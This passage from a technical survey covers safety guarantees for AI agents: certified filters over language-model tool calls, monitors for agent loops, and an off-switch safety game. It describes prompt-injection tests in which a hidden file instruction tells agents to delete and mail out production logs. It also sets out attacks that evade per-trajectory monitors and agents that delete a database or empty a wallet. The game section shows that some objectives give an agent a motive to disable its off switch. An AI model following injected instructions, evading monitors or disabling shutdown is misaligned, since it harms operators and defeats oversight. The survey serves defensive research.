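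If the agent's lifetime has no known end, the budget has to cover infinitely many steps. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) does this for a system that keeps modifying itself, testing each proposed change and adopting it only if the evidence shows an improvement. The k-th test has at most a δ/(k(k + 1)) chance of wrongly approving a change. These limits add up to δ over infinitely many tests, so the chance of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement is at most δ, even if the errors depend on one another. If the number of tests is known to be K, the limit for each can be δ/K.

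In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), the system also has a fixed number of rounds. By default, it divides its remaining error budget equally among the rounds left, and a language model can then raise or lower the share for a particular round.

These budgets cover mistaken decisions to adopt a change, not all the harm a change might do. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that restoring an earlier configuration doesn't undo what the agent has already done in the outside world.

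If a fixed risk budget has to cover unlimited time, the risk allowed per step must fall. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, this means that later changes need more evidence, though the amount grows slowly. Suppose δ is 5%, scores run from 0 to 1, and a test should detect an average improvement of 0.1 with a probability of 90%. By the paper's formula, about 2,400 test cases are enough for the first change, 6,300 for the thousandth and 9,900 for the millionth.

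Scrivens reaches a much less favourable result for safety checks whose evidence does not improve. Such a check classifies each change by features that safe and dangerous changes may share, so it can accept fewer dangerous changes only by also accepting fewer safe ones. If the risk at step n falls like 1/nᵖ with p greater than 1, Scrivens proves under mild conditions that the expected total number of useful changes the system accepts is finite. The result may not cover some risk schedules that fall more slowly but still have a finite sum.

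The trade-off is already severe over finite periods. In one of Scrivens's calculations, a system considers a million changes and is allowed to accept one dangerous change on average. The best classifier then accepts at most about 87 useful changes, while a check that accepts a change only if it can prove the change safe could accept about 500,000. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, such a check accepted 35% of the safe changes and no dangerous ones, although its proofs relied on estimates of how sensitive the model is to changes in its parameters.

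## A language-model agent behind a certified filter

Most shields in the previous section require known probabilities of failure, but nobody knows these probabilities for a language model that runs commands on a company's files. Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs of earlier runs. Their certificate bounds the probability of irreversible harm within a fixed number of tool calls, and it holds for every model behind their filter, even one trying to do harm.

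### From transcripts to predicates

A language model chooses each tool call from a transcript of every earlier prompt, call and reply. The number of possible transcripts has no limit, so an engineer replaces each one with the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, called *predicates*. For an agent that works on files, the predicates might include whether it is inside a protected directory and whether it has permission to write. The answers form the state, so four predicates give at most 16 states. The engineer also sorts tool calls into a finite list of types. One of them is HALT, which hands control to a human and ends the episode.

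Baheri and Wei make four assumptions:

- **The predicates carry all relevant history.** Given the current state and action, the rest of the transcript has no effect on the probabilities of the next state. The model may still use the whole transcript to choose its action.
- **Harm is irreversible.** No action leads out of an unsafe state.
- **HALT is safe.** No harm can occur after the agent halts.
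- **The environment ignores which model acts.** A file system responds to a delete command in the same way whichever model sent it. A person who trusts one model more than another would violate this assumption.

The system is then a Markov decision process with unknown probabilities.

### What the logs can establish

For each state and action, the logs list the states that followed. The share of each outcome in that list can be a misleading estimate of its probability, because earlier outcomes affect what the agent does next. Suppose a command works half the time and the agent repeats it until it works. Each episode has one success in N attempts, and the success rate 1/N averages about 0.69 across episodes, although the true probability is 0.5.

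Baheri and Wei therefore fix a sample size n for each state and action before looking at any data. They use the first n recorded outcomes and discard the rest. If the logs contain fewer than n, they treat the probabilities as completely unknown. The engineer also has to list the k states that could follow each action. Including extra states only weakens the certificate, but omitting a possible one invalidates it.

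Let p̂ be the observed shares. The *confidence set* contains every probability distribution q over the listed outcomes whose total difference from p̂, Σ|q(s′) − p̂(s′)|, is at most

β = √((2/n) · ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ)).

Here R is the number of state-action pairs, and δ is the permitted probability of error, such as 5%. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the confidence sets contain the true probabilities. An action with only one possible outcome, such as HALT, needs no estimate.

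The storage agent's attempts to archive sometimes fail. Suppose that 40 of 4,000 recorded attempts failed. With two outcomes and one uncertain action, β is about 0.043. Raising one probability by x lowers the other by x, so the total difference is 2x. The true failure rate could therefore be up to 2.15 percentage points above the observed 1%, or about 3.1%.

### Why one certificate covers every model

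Let D(s) be the set of actions that the filter allows in state s, and C(s, a) the confidence set for action a. The certificate V̄ₖ(s) bounds the probability of harm within k more tool calls. It is always 1 in unsafe states and 0 after HALT. In every other state, V̄₀(s) = 0 and

V̄ₖ(s) = max over a in D(s) of max over q in C(s, a) of Σ q(s′) V̄ₖ₋₁(s′).

The inner maximum is easy to find by shifting up to β/2 of the probability from the least dangerous outcomes to the most dangerous. For the storage agent, this gives a risk of 3.1% over one round and 14.8% over five. If the observed failure rate were exact, the risk over five rounds would be 4.9%.

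In the original storage game, the agent tried to stay safe and only the environment opposed it. This calculation treats the language model as an opponent too, assuming that it always picks the most dangerous action the filter allows. It also assumes that the unknown probabilities take the worst values consistent with the logs.

A real model can remember the whole transcript, change its behaviour over time or choose at random. But by the first assumption, none of this affects what an action does in a given state. The expected risk after any allowed action is at most the maximum in the formula, and choosing at random among several actions can't be riskier than choosing the worst of them. By induction on k, no model's risk can exceed V̄ₖ. An operator can therefore replace the model without recalculating the certificate, as long as the tools, permissions and predicates stay the same.

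The same logs can help choose the filter. The confidence sets don't depend on D, so if they contain the true probabilities, the bound is correct for every filter at once. Baheri and Wei's algorithm starts by allowing every action, then forbids one at a time until the certificate meets the chosen limit. It gives priority to forbidding actions that add a lot of risk and that a normal run rarely uses. It always finds a filter, since it can fall back on allowing only HALT, but it may forbid more than necessary.

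*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) also lets an adversary choose the unknown probabilities, and its shield allows exactly the policies that are safe against this adversary. Heck and colleagues' proof that no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive does not apply here, because the agent must declare how it divides its remaining risk budget among the possible next states. In the example with a fatal action on the left and another on the right, the agent could assign a budget of 1 to the left and 0 to the right, which averages to the limit of 1/2. The shield would then block the fatal action only on the right. Baheri and Wei's filter requires no such declaration.

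### A grid with a known answer

Baheri and Wei could compare the certificate with the true risk on a simulated 7-by-7 grid. The central 3-by-3 block is unsafe, and the agent has 16 moves to get from one corner to the opposite one. Each move slips with probability 0.16. Without a filter, the worst possible controller almost always reaches the unsafe block.

The algorithm used 12,000 logged episodes and a risk limit of 10% to produce a filter with a certified risk of 7.2% and a true worst-case risk of 0.9%. Three controllers then ran behind the filter for 40,000 episodes each. The controller that always made the most dangerous allowed move reached the unsafe block in 1.0% of episodes, compared with 0.0% for both a competent controller and a random one.

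The certificate was eight times the true risk because the data were limited. For the same filter, it fell from 0.189 with 3,000 episodes to 0.023 with 120,000. The method also restricted the agent more by using only the first n recorded outcomes. The filter forbade 50.5% of state-action pairs, compared with 25.5% if the algorithm could have used every outcome.

The 95% confidence refers to the random draw of the logs, so Baheri and Wei repeated the procedure with 100 independent sets of logs at each of two sizes, 2,500 and 12,000 episodes. The true risk stayed below both the certificate and the limit in all 200 cases. It averaged 0.002 with the smaller logs and 0.008 with the larger ones, because the larger logs gave tighter confidence sets and the algorithm had to forbid less.

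### A hazard that is missing from the logs

The second test used a simulated file system. The agent had to change a file in a production directory after obtaining confirmation. It could cause harm either by giving itself write permission in production before confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending a message. The 4,000 logged episodes came from a scripted agent that never did either. Each episode could last at most 10 executed calls.

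Baheri and Wei built five filters from these logs and averaged the results over 200 repetitions. A competent agent completed the task 99% of the time behind each filter.

| Filter | Certified risk | Risk with an adversary | Combinations forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids anything seen fewer than 10 times | none given | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Observed shares taken as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
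| Certificate for the logging agent only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Baheri and Wei's filter | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The third filter certifies zero risk because harm never occurred in the logs, yet an adversary behind it causes harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter treats an action with too few records as completely unknown and blocks it if a listed outcome could lead to harm, so the logs have to cover normal work but don't need to include disasters.

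### Seven controllers behind one filter

Baheri and Wei then kept the filter and replaced the scripted agent with Qwen2.5 language models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at two levels of randomness. Including the scripted agent, they tested seven controllers for 150 episodes each. In 39 of the 150, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. When a model proposed a forbidden call, the filter blocked it and the model could try again. The fourth refusal in a row triggered HALT.

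None of the 1,050 episodes with the filter ended in harm. The table shows five of the seven controllers:

| Controller | Harm without filter | Success without filter | Success with filter | Blocked calls per 100 executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0 |
| 1.5B, no randomness | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 42.0 |
| 3B, no randomness | 78.7% | 3.3% | 38.7% | 43.4 |
| 7B, no randomness | 20.7% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 6.5 |
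| 7B, with randomness | 21.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% | 6.1 |

Without randomness, the 7B model caused harm only under attack, in 31 of the 39 attacked episodes. The filter blocked all 39 attempts to delete and left the model's success rate unchanged.

The 3B model succeeded much more often behind the filter. Without it, the model gave itself permissions before getting confirmation. When the filter blocked the permission call and prompted the model again, the model went back for the confirmation and could often finish the task. A filter that halted at the first refusal would have prevented this recovery.

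This result fits a more general point in *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) that once blocking changes what an agent proposes next, runs without a filter may not show how useful the agent will be behind one. The safety certificate doesn't have this problem because it covers every possible sequence of proposals.

The Qwen2.5 models are weak by the standards of late 2026. The certificate would hold equally for a stronger model, because the calculation already assumes the worst choice among the allowed actions. But a stronger model might find a route to harm that the engineer's description leaves out, such as writing a script that another program later runs.

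### Testing for a missing predicate

Logs can sometimes show that the description is incomplete. If the predicates carry all relevant history, the next state depends on the current state and action, but not on the previous state. Baheri and Wei tested this for every combination of state and action with enough data. They found no dependence on the previous state in any of the 160 combinations on the grid or the 15 in the file system. When they removed the predicate for confirmation, they found a dependence in 4 of the 7 combinations they could test. Without that predicate, agents with and without confirmation can be in the same state.

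A passed test doesn't prove the assumption. This one detects only dependence on the previous state, and only in situations that the logs cover.

Baheri and Wei also calculate how much a small violation could raise the certificate. If earlier history can change the probabilities of the next state by a total of at most η, the certificate over T steps rises by up to Tη/2. On the grid, an η of 0.01 could add 0.08, which is more than the original certificate of 0.072. The test could hardly detect such a small effect, because chance alone can produce differences of about 0.17 there.

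### Rules about the order of tool calls

Some rules for agents don't require probabilities. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of tool calls. One rule requires a shop's customer-support agent to confirm that a customer owns an order before looking up its details.

Agent-C translates such rules into logic. When the model generates a tool call, a solver checks whether the record so far, with the new call added, has some continuation that satisfies all the rules. If not, Agent-C rejects the call and the model generates another. With open models, Agent-C can go back to an earlier point in the text of the call. With commercial models, it has to request a whole new call.

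Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on customer service for a shop and an airline, and added 17 adversarial tasks for each. With Agent-C, every run followed the rules. The method guarantees this as long as the formal rules express what the operator intended. On the adversarial shop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did harm in 29.4% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it.

As with the 3B model, blocking wrong calls often helped the agent finish its work. The share of ordinary shop tasks that the open model Qwen3-32B completed without breaking a rule rose from 25.5% to 53.3%. Stronger models gained less. The 2026 conference version of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports an average increase of about 3 percentage points for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

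Agent-C requires every run to end, which matters for rules such as "after opening a file, the agent must close it". When the model tries to finish, the solver checks whether the run may stop, and Agent-C ends the run with an error if a file is still open. In an endless run, this check never happens. However long a file has been open, the agent could still close it later, so Agent-C would let the agent put this off forever.

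Ray proves that the same limit applies to any filter that decides on each call before it takes effect and never interferes with an agent that would have followed the rules. Such a filter can enforce only safety properties. For example, it can't guarantee that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. If it allows a payment, it can't take the money back when no confirmation comes. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that would have confirmed.

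### Warnings based on predicted risk

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor, originally called Pro2Guard, that estimates how likely the current run is to stay safe. The monitor also reduces the run to predicates and uses probabilities from logs. But these probabilities reflect the agent's usual choices as well as its environment, so a new language model would need new logs. When the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold θ, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

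Wang and colleagues tested both responses on simulated household tasks with the model GPT-4o-mini:

| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe runs but also most of the useful work. Warnings preserved much more of the work but left more unsafe runs. The monitor learned from only 30 runs per task, but Wang and colleagues calculate that a formal guarantee for these tasks would require between 530 and 100,000.

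In a driving simulator, the monitor warned before every violation in seven scenarios. With θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe runs, but the false-alarm rate was 75% with θ = 0.5 and 100% with θ = 0.7.

This design has a further problem when the agent runs without end, because it counts a run as safe only if the agent never reaches an unsafe state. If the learned model has finitely many states and an unsafe state is reachable from all of them, the probability of staying safe forever is 0, so the monitor would intervene at every step, whatever the threshold. To be useful, the monitor would have to predict the risk over a fixed horizon, which Wang and colleagues mention as an option.

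### Recovering instead of stopping

A car heading for an obstacle is still in danger if its controller refuses to act. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) therefore train ReGuard, a guardrail that replaces dangerous actions with safe ones. ReGuard consists of a monitor and a recovery policy.

Its definition of safety has no horizon. Let ℓ(s) measure how far state s is from failure, with negative values for failure itself. The value of a situation is

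V = max over policies of the minimum of ℓ(sₜ) over all times t ≥ 0.

In situations where V is at least 0, some policy keeps the system out of failure forever. These situations correspond to the safe region of a safety game. ReGuard works with text descriptions of situations and learns an approximation of V by trial and error in a simulator, so it has no proof of safety.

In a driving simulation, ReGuard's recovery policy reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A comparison policy with direct access to the simulator's state succeeded in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%. ReGuard's monitor overestimated the chance of recovery and flagged only 56% of the actions after which ReGuard's recovery policy failed.

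Pandya and colleagues also put the same guardrail around several driving models of different sizes, and it improved the success rate of each. A monitor trained to look only one step ahead did much worse, even with a good recovery policy, because it raised the alarm too late for recovery.

In a shopping test, an agent could remove up to five items from a cart and had to bring the total below $50 before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, while the small model it was trained from succeeded with five. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training.

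### From ten calls to endless operation

Baheri and Wei's experiments cover at most 16 steps per episode. The storage agent illustrates what happens to such a certificate over longer periods. The table assumes that 1% of the recorded attempts failed and that this is also the true rate:

| Rounds | True risk | Certificate from 4,000 attempts | Certificate from 400,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.1% | 1.2% |
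| 5 | 4.9% | 14.8% | 5.9% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 47.2% | 21.7% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 95.9% | 70.5% |

More data bring the certificate closer to the true risk but don't reduce the risk itself. Baheri and Wei prove that, if the logs cover all the relevant actions, the gap between the certificate and the true risk is at most proportional to T/√M, where T is the horizon and M is the number of logged episodes. To extend the horizon tenfold without loosening this bound, an engineer needs a hundred times as many logged episodes.

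Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' risk budget covers the whole run, however long it is. But no policy can keep this storage agent within such a budget, since its disk is certain to overflow eventually.

HALT also makes a bounded task easier than endless operation. In the file system, an episode that ends in HALT counts as safe, and nothing more can go wrong. An always-on agent has to resume work after the human has dealt with the problem. Each new episode has its own risk allowance, and these add up.

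The test results alone do not rule out such an accumulation of risk. With 95% confidence, 1,050 episodes without harm show only that the average rate of harm is below about 0.29% per episode. At a rate of 0.29%, an agent would more likely than not cause harm within 240 episodes.

If the certificate is exactly zero for at least as many steps as there are states, it is zero for any number of steps. A positive certificate requires a chain of allowed actions and listed outcomes that leads to harm. The shortest such chain never visits a state twice, so if none exists within that many steps, no longer one exists either. The filter then keeps the agent inside a safe region, which the attractor algorithm could also find from the lists of possible outcomes, without using probabilities.

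The filter for the file system may be of this kind. Its certificate is zero to two decimal places, but its horizon is 10 calls, fewer than the 16 combinations of predicates. Even an exact zero would hold only while the lists of possible outcomes were complete, and a tool update could add an outcome the engineer had not listed.

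## An agent loop over many iterations: safety state that must persist

Baheri and Wei's certificate covers a single episode. An always-on agent starts each new stretch of work in the state its earlier work left, and it can do harm if it loses track of that state. In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which had its own cryptocurrency wallet and social media account, tried to give a stranger about $300 worth of tokens but sent everything it had. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an AI incident database entry, reports that the loss was $441,000 and that blockchain transactions are irreversible.

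In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the agent's builder, pashpashpash, traces the mistake to a crash. A tool call's name had exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit, and the session would not load again. The builder started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. Its files on disk had survived, including notes on its character and tools, but none recorded that strangers had earlier given it 52 million tokens. The agent recovered from the transcripts its habit of buying tokens for people who begged for money. It bought some, checked its balance, mistook the whole balance for what it had just bought, and sent it all.

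The software normally prompts the agent to save important facts before it shortens a long conversation, but it had no such step before a crash.

The rule "buy tokens, then send the balance" is safe only if the wallet is empty before the purchase. After the reset, the agent's belief set should have included the possibility that the wallet already held tokens. Checking the balance both before and after the purchase would have prevented the mistake.

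Some actions that look final can be undone, though nobody could recall Lobstar Wilde's tokens. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software serves rental businesses, but the company had the data back two days later, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026).

### Why safe iterations can add up to an unsafe run

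*Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that run as *autonomous loops*. After a person gives one instruction, the loop finds work in places such as issue trackers and message feeds, plans it, carries it out with tools, checks the result, saves a record and decides whether to continue. Each pass is an *iteration*, and the agent's run on one piece of work is a *trajectory*.

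Most safeguards for agents cover one trajectory at a time. They may count recent violations, restrict permissions or keep restore points, but this state returns to fixed starting values when the next trajectory begins, which Wu and colleagues call *per-trajectory reset*. An attacker's progress carries over because it is stored in the memory and the work queue, which the loop is designed to preserve.

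The slow storage agent, which can archive only 1 unit per turn, is certain to be safe for two rounds if it starts with an empty disk. Suppose an operator runs it for two rounds at a time and relies on this guarantee for every run. The first run can end with 2 units on the disk. The guarantee then doesn't apply to the second run, whose first delivery can cause an overflow.

Guarantees for successive runs don't combine automatically, just as those for two disks side by side don't. Each run has to end in a state that satisfies the next run's assumption, as the normal agent's runs do.

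"Never overflow" is a condition on the whole infinite play, so the state of the game must include whatever earlier iterations left behind. For the disk, this is one number. For an agent loop, it includes saved memory, unfinished work, and facts that nobody can recover by inspecting the present world, such as which requests a supervisor has refused. A safe strategy can ignore history only if the current state already contains all of this.

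### Runs that look the same to a monitor

Suppose a supervisor refuses a refund on Monday, and the request returns on Thursday with an authorization from the week before. The refusal overrides the authorization, so the agent should not pay. In a harmless run, the same request arrives on Thursday with the same authorization, but nobody has refused it. If the refusal was made in the work queue, hidden from the monitor, the monitor sees the same events in both runs.

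Wu and colleagues prove that no monitor can separate such runs. Let V₁, …, V_N be everything the monitor sees over N iterations, including any saved memory that the agent recalls. Whether it raises an alarm in iteration i depends only on Vᵢ and perhaps on some random numbers. If these have the same joint probability distribution in harmful and harmless runs, so do the alarms. Therefore

P(at least one alarm in a harmful run) = P(at least one alarm in a harmless run).

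A monitor that catches 99% of the harmful runs must also raise a false alarm in 99% of the harmless ones. Using a more capable model as the monitor doesn't change this, because the proof assumes nothing about how the monitor decides.

A monitor that also has the date of the refusal can always tell the two kinds of run apart by comparing that date with the date of the authorization. A longer record of V₁, …, V_N would not help, because it would be the same in both. The storage agent with a badly placed sensor had the same difficulty.

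The condition in the proof is demanding, and resetting the monitor for each trajectory is not enough to satisfy it. Even a monitor that resets may detect the pieces of an attack if recalled memory brings them back together. The result also applies only to detection. Preventing the refund requires comparing the dates before the payment.

### How soon a fading risk score forgets

A designer could let the monitor remember earlier trouble through a risk score that fades over time. Let rᵢ be the strength of the evidence of an attack in iteration i. The score is

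Ξᵢ = max(rᵢ, γΞᵢ₋₁),

where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The loop blocks risky tasks while the score is at least θ. Suppose evidence of strength ρ arrives, with ρ at least θ and no higher score left over from before, and nothing suspicious follows. After k more iterations the score is γᵏρ. It first falls below θ after

k\* = ⌊ln(ρ/θ) / ln(1/γ)⌋ + 1

iterations, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This number does not depend on how long the loop runs. With ρ = 0.8 and θ = 0.5, the waits are:

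| γ | Iterations until the loop allows risky tasks again |
|---|---|
| 0 (reset every time) | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 47 |
| 0.999 | 470 |

If the loop runs once a minute, even the last of these waits is less than eight hours. An attacker whose first attempt fails can try again the next day.

The rule "after evidence of an attack, no risky task runs until an operator clears it" is a safety property. Its safety automaton needs one bit of memory, which changes only when evidence arrives or the operator gives clearance. A score that fades over time eventually loses that bit, even if the operator has not given clearance.

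### A defence that keeps its records

Wu and colleagues propose LoopHarness, which surrounds an existing single-trajectory defence with five parts. None of them resets during a session.

- The **intake check** examines the source, scope and authorization of each piece of work, and keeps a list of refused work.
- The **risk score** follows the formula above until an event breaks one of the loop's own rules, for example by forging the source of a request. From then on γ is 1, so the score can rise but never fall.
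- The **memory guard** stores memory in a log that the loop can only extend. Each entry carries a code computed from a secret key, the entry and the previous code, so an attacker without the key cannot alter old entries unnoticed.
- The **arbiter** compares the agent's report of an iteration with what its tools actually did. It applies fixed rules first and may then consult a different language model once.
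- The **governor** counts suspect irreversible actions, narrows the agent's permissions as the risk score rises, and halts the loop when a limit is reached.

If the memory guard finds tampering, it can restore an earlier version of the log, but the counters keep their current values. An attacker therefore can't regain a used-up allowance by forcing a restoration.

Only evidence of an attack raises the lasting score. A high-impact action or an uncertain result from the checker can trigger a closer review in the same iteration but does not affect later ones. Without this separation, an agent that made a long series of legitimate deletions would gradually lose its permissions.

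Evidence other than violations of checkable rules, such as suspicious wording, still counts for less over time. An attacker who breaks no checkable rule can therefore wait for the score to fall.

### A bound that does not grow

Let U be the number of unauthorized irreversible actions in N iterations. Wu and colleagues prove that, against any attacker,

E[U] ≤ B + m − 1 + m/δ.

Here E[U] is the expected value of U, and the other symbols mean:

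- B is the budget. The governor halts the loop once it has counted B suspect irreversible actions.
- m is the largest number of irreversible actions that the loop can take in one iteration.
- δ is the arbiter's minimum chance of catching an iteration that contains an unauthorized action which the written rules accept.

The proof assumes that every irreversible action passes through one gate that counts it, that the loop halts whenever the arbiter catches something, and that the governor's count never falls.

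Each unauthorized action that breaks a written rule raises the count. At the governor's last test before the halt, the count is at most B − 1, and at most m more actions can follow before the next test, so at most B + m − 1 of these violations can occur. This bound is certain even if the checking model helps the attacker, because applying the written rules doesn't require a language model.

The remaining unauthorized actions satisfy the written rules, but the operator would not have wanted them. Each iteration that contains one has at least a δ chance of being the last, so the expected number of such iterations is at most 1/δ. Each contains at most m of these actions, so the expected number of these actions is at most m/δ.

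With B = 3, m = 2 and δ = 0.5, the bound is 8. With δ = 0.05, it is 44. Both bounds hold whether the loop runs for ten iterations or ten million. By contrast, a loop that never halts and has at least a 1% chance of an unauthorized action in every iteration would average at least 100,000 unauthorized actions over ten million iterations.

The bound on the expected number of unauthorized actions does not depend on N, but it is never zero. Even with B = 1, m = 1 and δ = 1 it is 2, because the governor counts an action, and the arbiter examines it, only after it has taken effect. A bound of 2 can hold even if an unauthorized action is certain to happen, and in a safety game where such an action is a bad state, the agent loses at the first one.

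The bound also doesn't account for the size of the damage. Lobstar Wilde emptied its wallet in one transfer. Its builder had told it to do whatever it wanted, so the transfer probably broke no written rule and would have fallen under m/δ. Wu and colleagues place such actions in the gap between what operators write and what they intend. Operators can narrow it with stricter rules, such as a maximum value for each gift.

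Finally, the bound owes its constancy to the halt, and restarting the loop with fresh counters brings a new allowance each time.

### What the tests measured

Wu and colleagues tested LoopHarness on 200 harmless tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of simulated tasks for agents that use tools. Each episode had ten iterations, with one task in each. They tried five kinds of attack on every task and paired each attack with a clean version of the same episode. The harmful task looked ordinary on its own and was a violation only because of another record, usually from an earlier iteration.

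| Kind of attack | Part aimed at it | Success against full system | Success without that part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused work returns with an old authorization | Intake check | 0% | 97.5% |
| Someone alters saved memory after a crash | Memory guard | 0% | 96.0% |
| A reported result contradicts what the tools did | Arbiter | 0% | 97.5% |
| A risky task arrives some time after a warning | Risk score | 0% | 97.0% |
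| A finished job comes in again | Governor | 0.5% | 97.0% |

Overall, 88.4% to 97.6% of the attacks succeeded against the five comparison systems, while 0.1% succeeded against LoopHarness. With LoopHarness, the agent still completed 96.9% of the clean target tasks, compared with 97.4% without any defence.

With the single-trajectory defence alone, 97.6% of the attacks got through, the same as with no defence. That is about the rate at which the agent completes these tasks. The attacks were designed so that a single-trajectory defence could not catch them, and each one targets a rule that some part of LoopHarness enforces. The results are therefore good evidence that the parts enforce their rules, but they provide little evidence about attacks that nobody wrote a rule for.

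Removing the governor had an effect that Wu and colleagues did not predict. In this case too, 97.0% of the delayed attacks succeeded, even though the risk score was still in place, because the score only preserves the warning and the governor is needed to act on it.

They also replaced the independent checking model with the agent's own model. Attack success stayed at 0.1%, but completion of clean tasks fell to 92.9%, mostly because the arbiter halted harmless runs.

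A separate test compared three versions of the risk score, with ρ = 0.8, θ = 0.5 and γ = 0.7 for the fading one. The formula predicts that the fading score will block an attack after one quiet iteration but not after two:

| Quiet iterations before the attack | Reset each time | Fading score | Score that never fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0% |

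In another set of tests, on tasks not used for tuning, the attacks left traces within a trajectory. The single-trajectory defence let 2.9% of them succeed in loops of 5 iterations and 6.2% in loops of both 10 and 20, while LoopHarness let none succeed. If each iteration had carried the same independent risk, the 5-iteration rate would imply about 11% at 20 iterations. Wu and colleagues explain that such a calculation can mislead because a deterministic filter that blocks an attack once will block it on every retry.

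The experiments don't provide a value for δ. Wu and colleagues let attackers who knew the whole defence adapt to it. LoopHarness countered at least 50.8% of the attempts in every variant, and no attack reached its final goal. But some of these attempts broke written rules, and δ concerns only those that the rules allow. The longest loops had 20 iterations, and each main experiment used one random seed and one assignment of models to roles.

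### An alarm that nobody clears

An attacker who can't make the loop do harm may still be able to stop its work. Wu and colleagues tested an attack whose only aim was to raise the permanent alarm. Under this attack, no episode with LoopHarness completed all its tasks, whereas every episode with the single-trajectory defence alone did. LoopHarness also recorded no forced halts, which are what alert the operator.

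Over an endless run, false alarms could have the same effect without any attacker. LoopHarness halted no clean episodes in the tests with up to 20 iterations. But if every iteration has the same small, independent chance of a false permanent alarm, one will almost surely occur eventually. The agent would then stay safe by refusing risky work forever, like the storage agent that keeps its intake closed.

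The loop can safely delete some records. If every authorization expires after 30 days, the loop can delete a refusal 30 days after recording it, because any authorization older than the refusal has expired by then. Evidence of an attacker has no such time limit, because the attacker can wait as long as the loop runs. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest using an authenticated order to lift the alarm for a specific scope, but the version of LoopHarness they tested has no such order.

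## An off switch: choosing which states count as losing

The bound on harm for LoopHarness holds only if the loop really stops when the governor or the arbiter halts it. An agent that is supposed to run forever may have a reason to prevent this, depending on which states its objective counts as losing. We can check this by adding an operator with an off switch to the storage game. Each round now has three steps:

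1. The environment adds 0, 1 or 2 units of data.
2. The agent archives up to 2 units. In the same turn it may also disable the switch, which nobody can then repair.
3. If the switch still works, the operator may press it. The agent then never acts again, but data keep arriving.

The disk starts empty and the switch starts in working order. The operator is part of the environment, so a safe strategy has to account for the operator pressing the switch after any of the agent's turns.

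### Four lists of bad states

| What counts as losing | What a safe agent does about the switch |
|---|---|
| Any overflow, or being off | disables it on the first turn |
| An overflow while the agent is on | leaves it alone or disables it |
| An overflow at any time | disables it on the first turn |
| An overflow while the agent is on, or disabling the switch | leaves it alone |

In all four versions, the agent must also leave at most 1 unit on the disk at the end of each turn.

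Suppose first that being off is a bad state. Every position where the switch works and the operator moves next is then in the attractor, because the operator can make the agent lose with one press. The agent can stay out of the attractor only by disabling the switch on its first turn, even if the operator never intends to use it. If the agent chose to archive its data and leave the switch alone, a post-posed shield computed from this game would replace that action with one that disables the switch.

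If being off is safe and ends the game, pressing the off switch can't make the agent lose. The maximally permissive strategy lets the agent either leave the switch alone or disable it, and the safety game provides no reason to prefer either. Another objective may provide a reason. An agent that earns a point for each unit it archives does better by disabling the switch, because it earns nothing once it is off.

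In the third version, an overflow after a press still counts as losing, but being off does not. Once the agent is off, nothing archives the data, so the environment can overflow the disk with its second delivery after the press. Every state in which the agent is off is therefore in the attractor, and the agent must again disable the switch on its first turn, although the list of bad states doesn't mention the switch. The operator can remove this motive without changing the objective by making the switch also close the intake. No more data then arrive after a press, and being off is safe.

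The last version treats having the switch disabled as a bad state. The agent can then stay safe by archiving and leaving the switch alone, but only because an overflow after a press doesn't count as losing. If it did, the agent would lose by disabling the switch and could also lose by leaving it alone, so the safe region would be empty.

### What never happens and what the agent never does

"The switch must never be disabled" could mean that nobody ever disables it, or only that the agent never does. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, call an objective *consequentialist* if it evaluates outcomes and *deontological* if it evaluates the agent's actions directly.

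Suppose a technician may remove the switch for repair after any of the agent's turns, and the agent can prevent this by locking the control panel. If a missing switch is a bad state, every safe strategy locks the panel on the first turn. The lock also keeps the operator from using the switch, so a rule meant to protect the switch makes it useless. If the rule only forbids the agent from disabling the switch, the agent has no reason to lock the panel.

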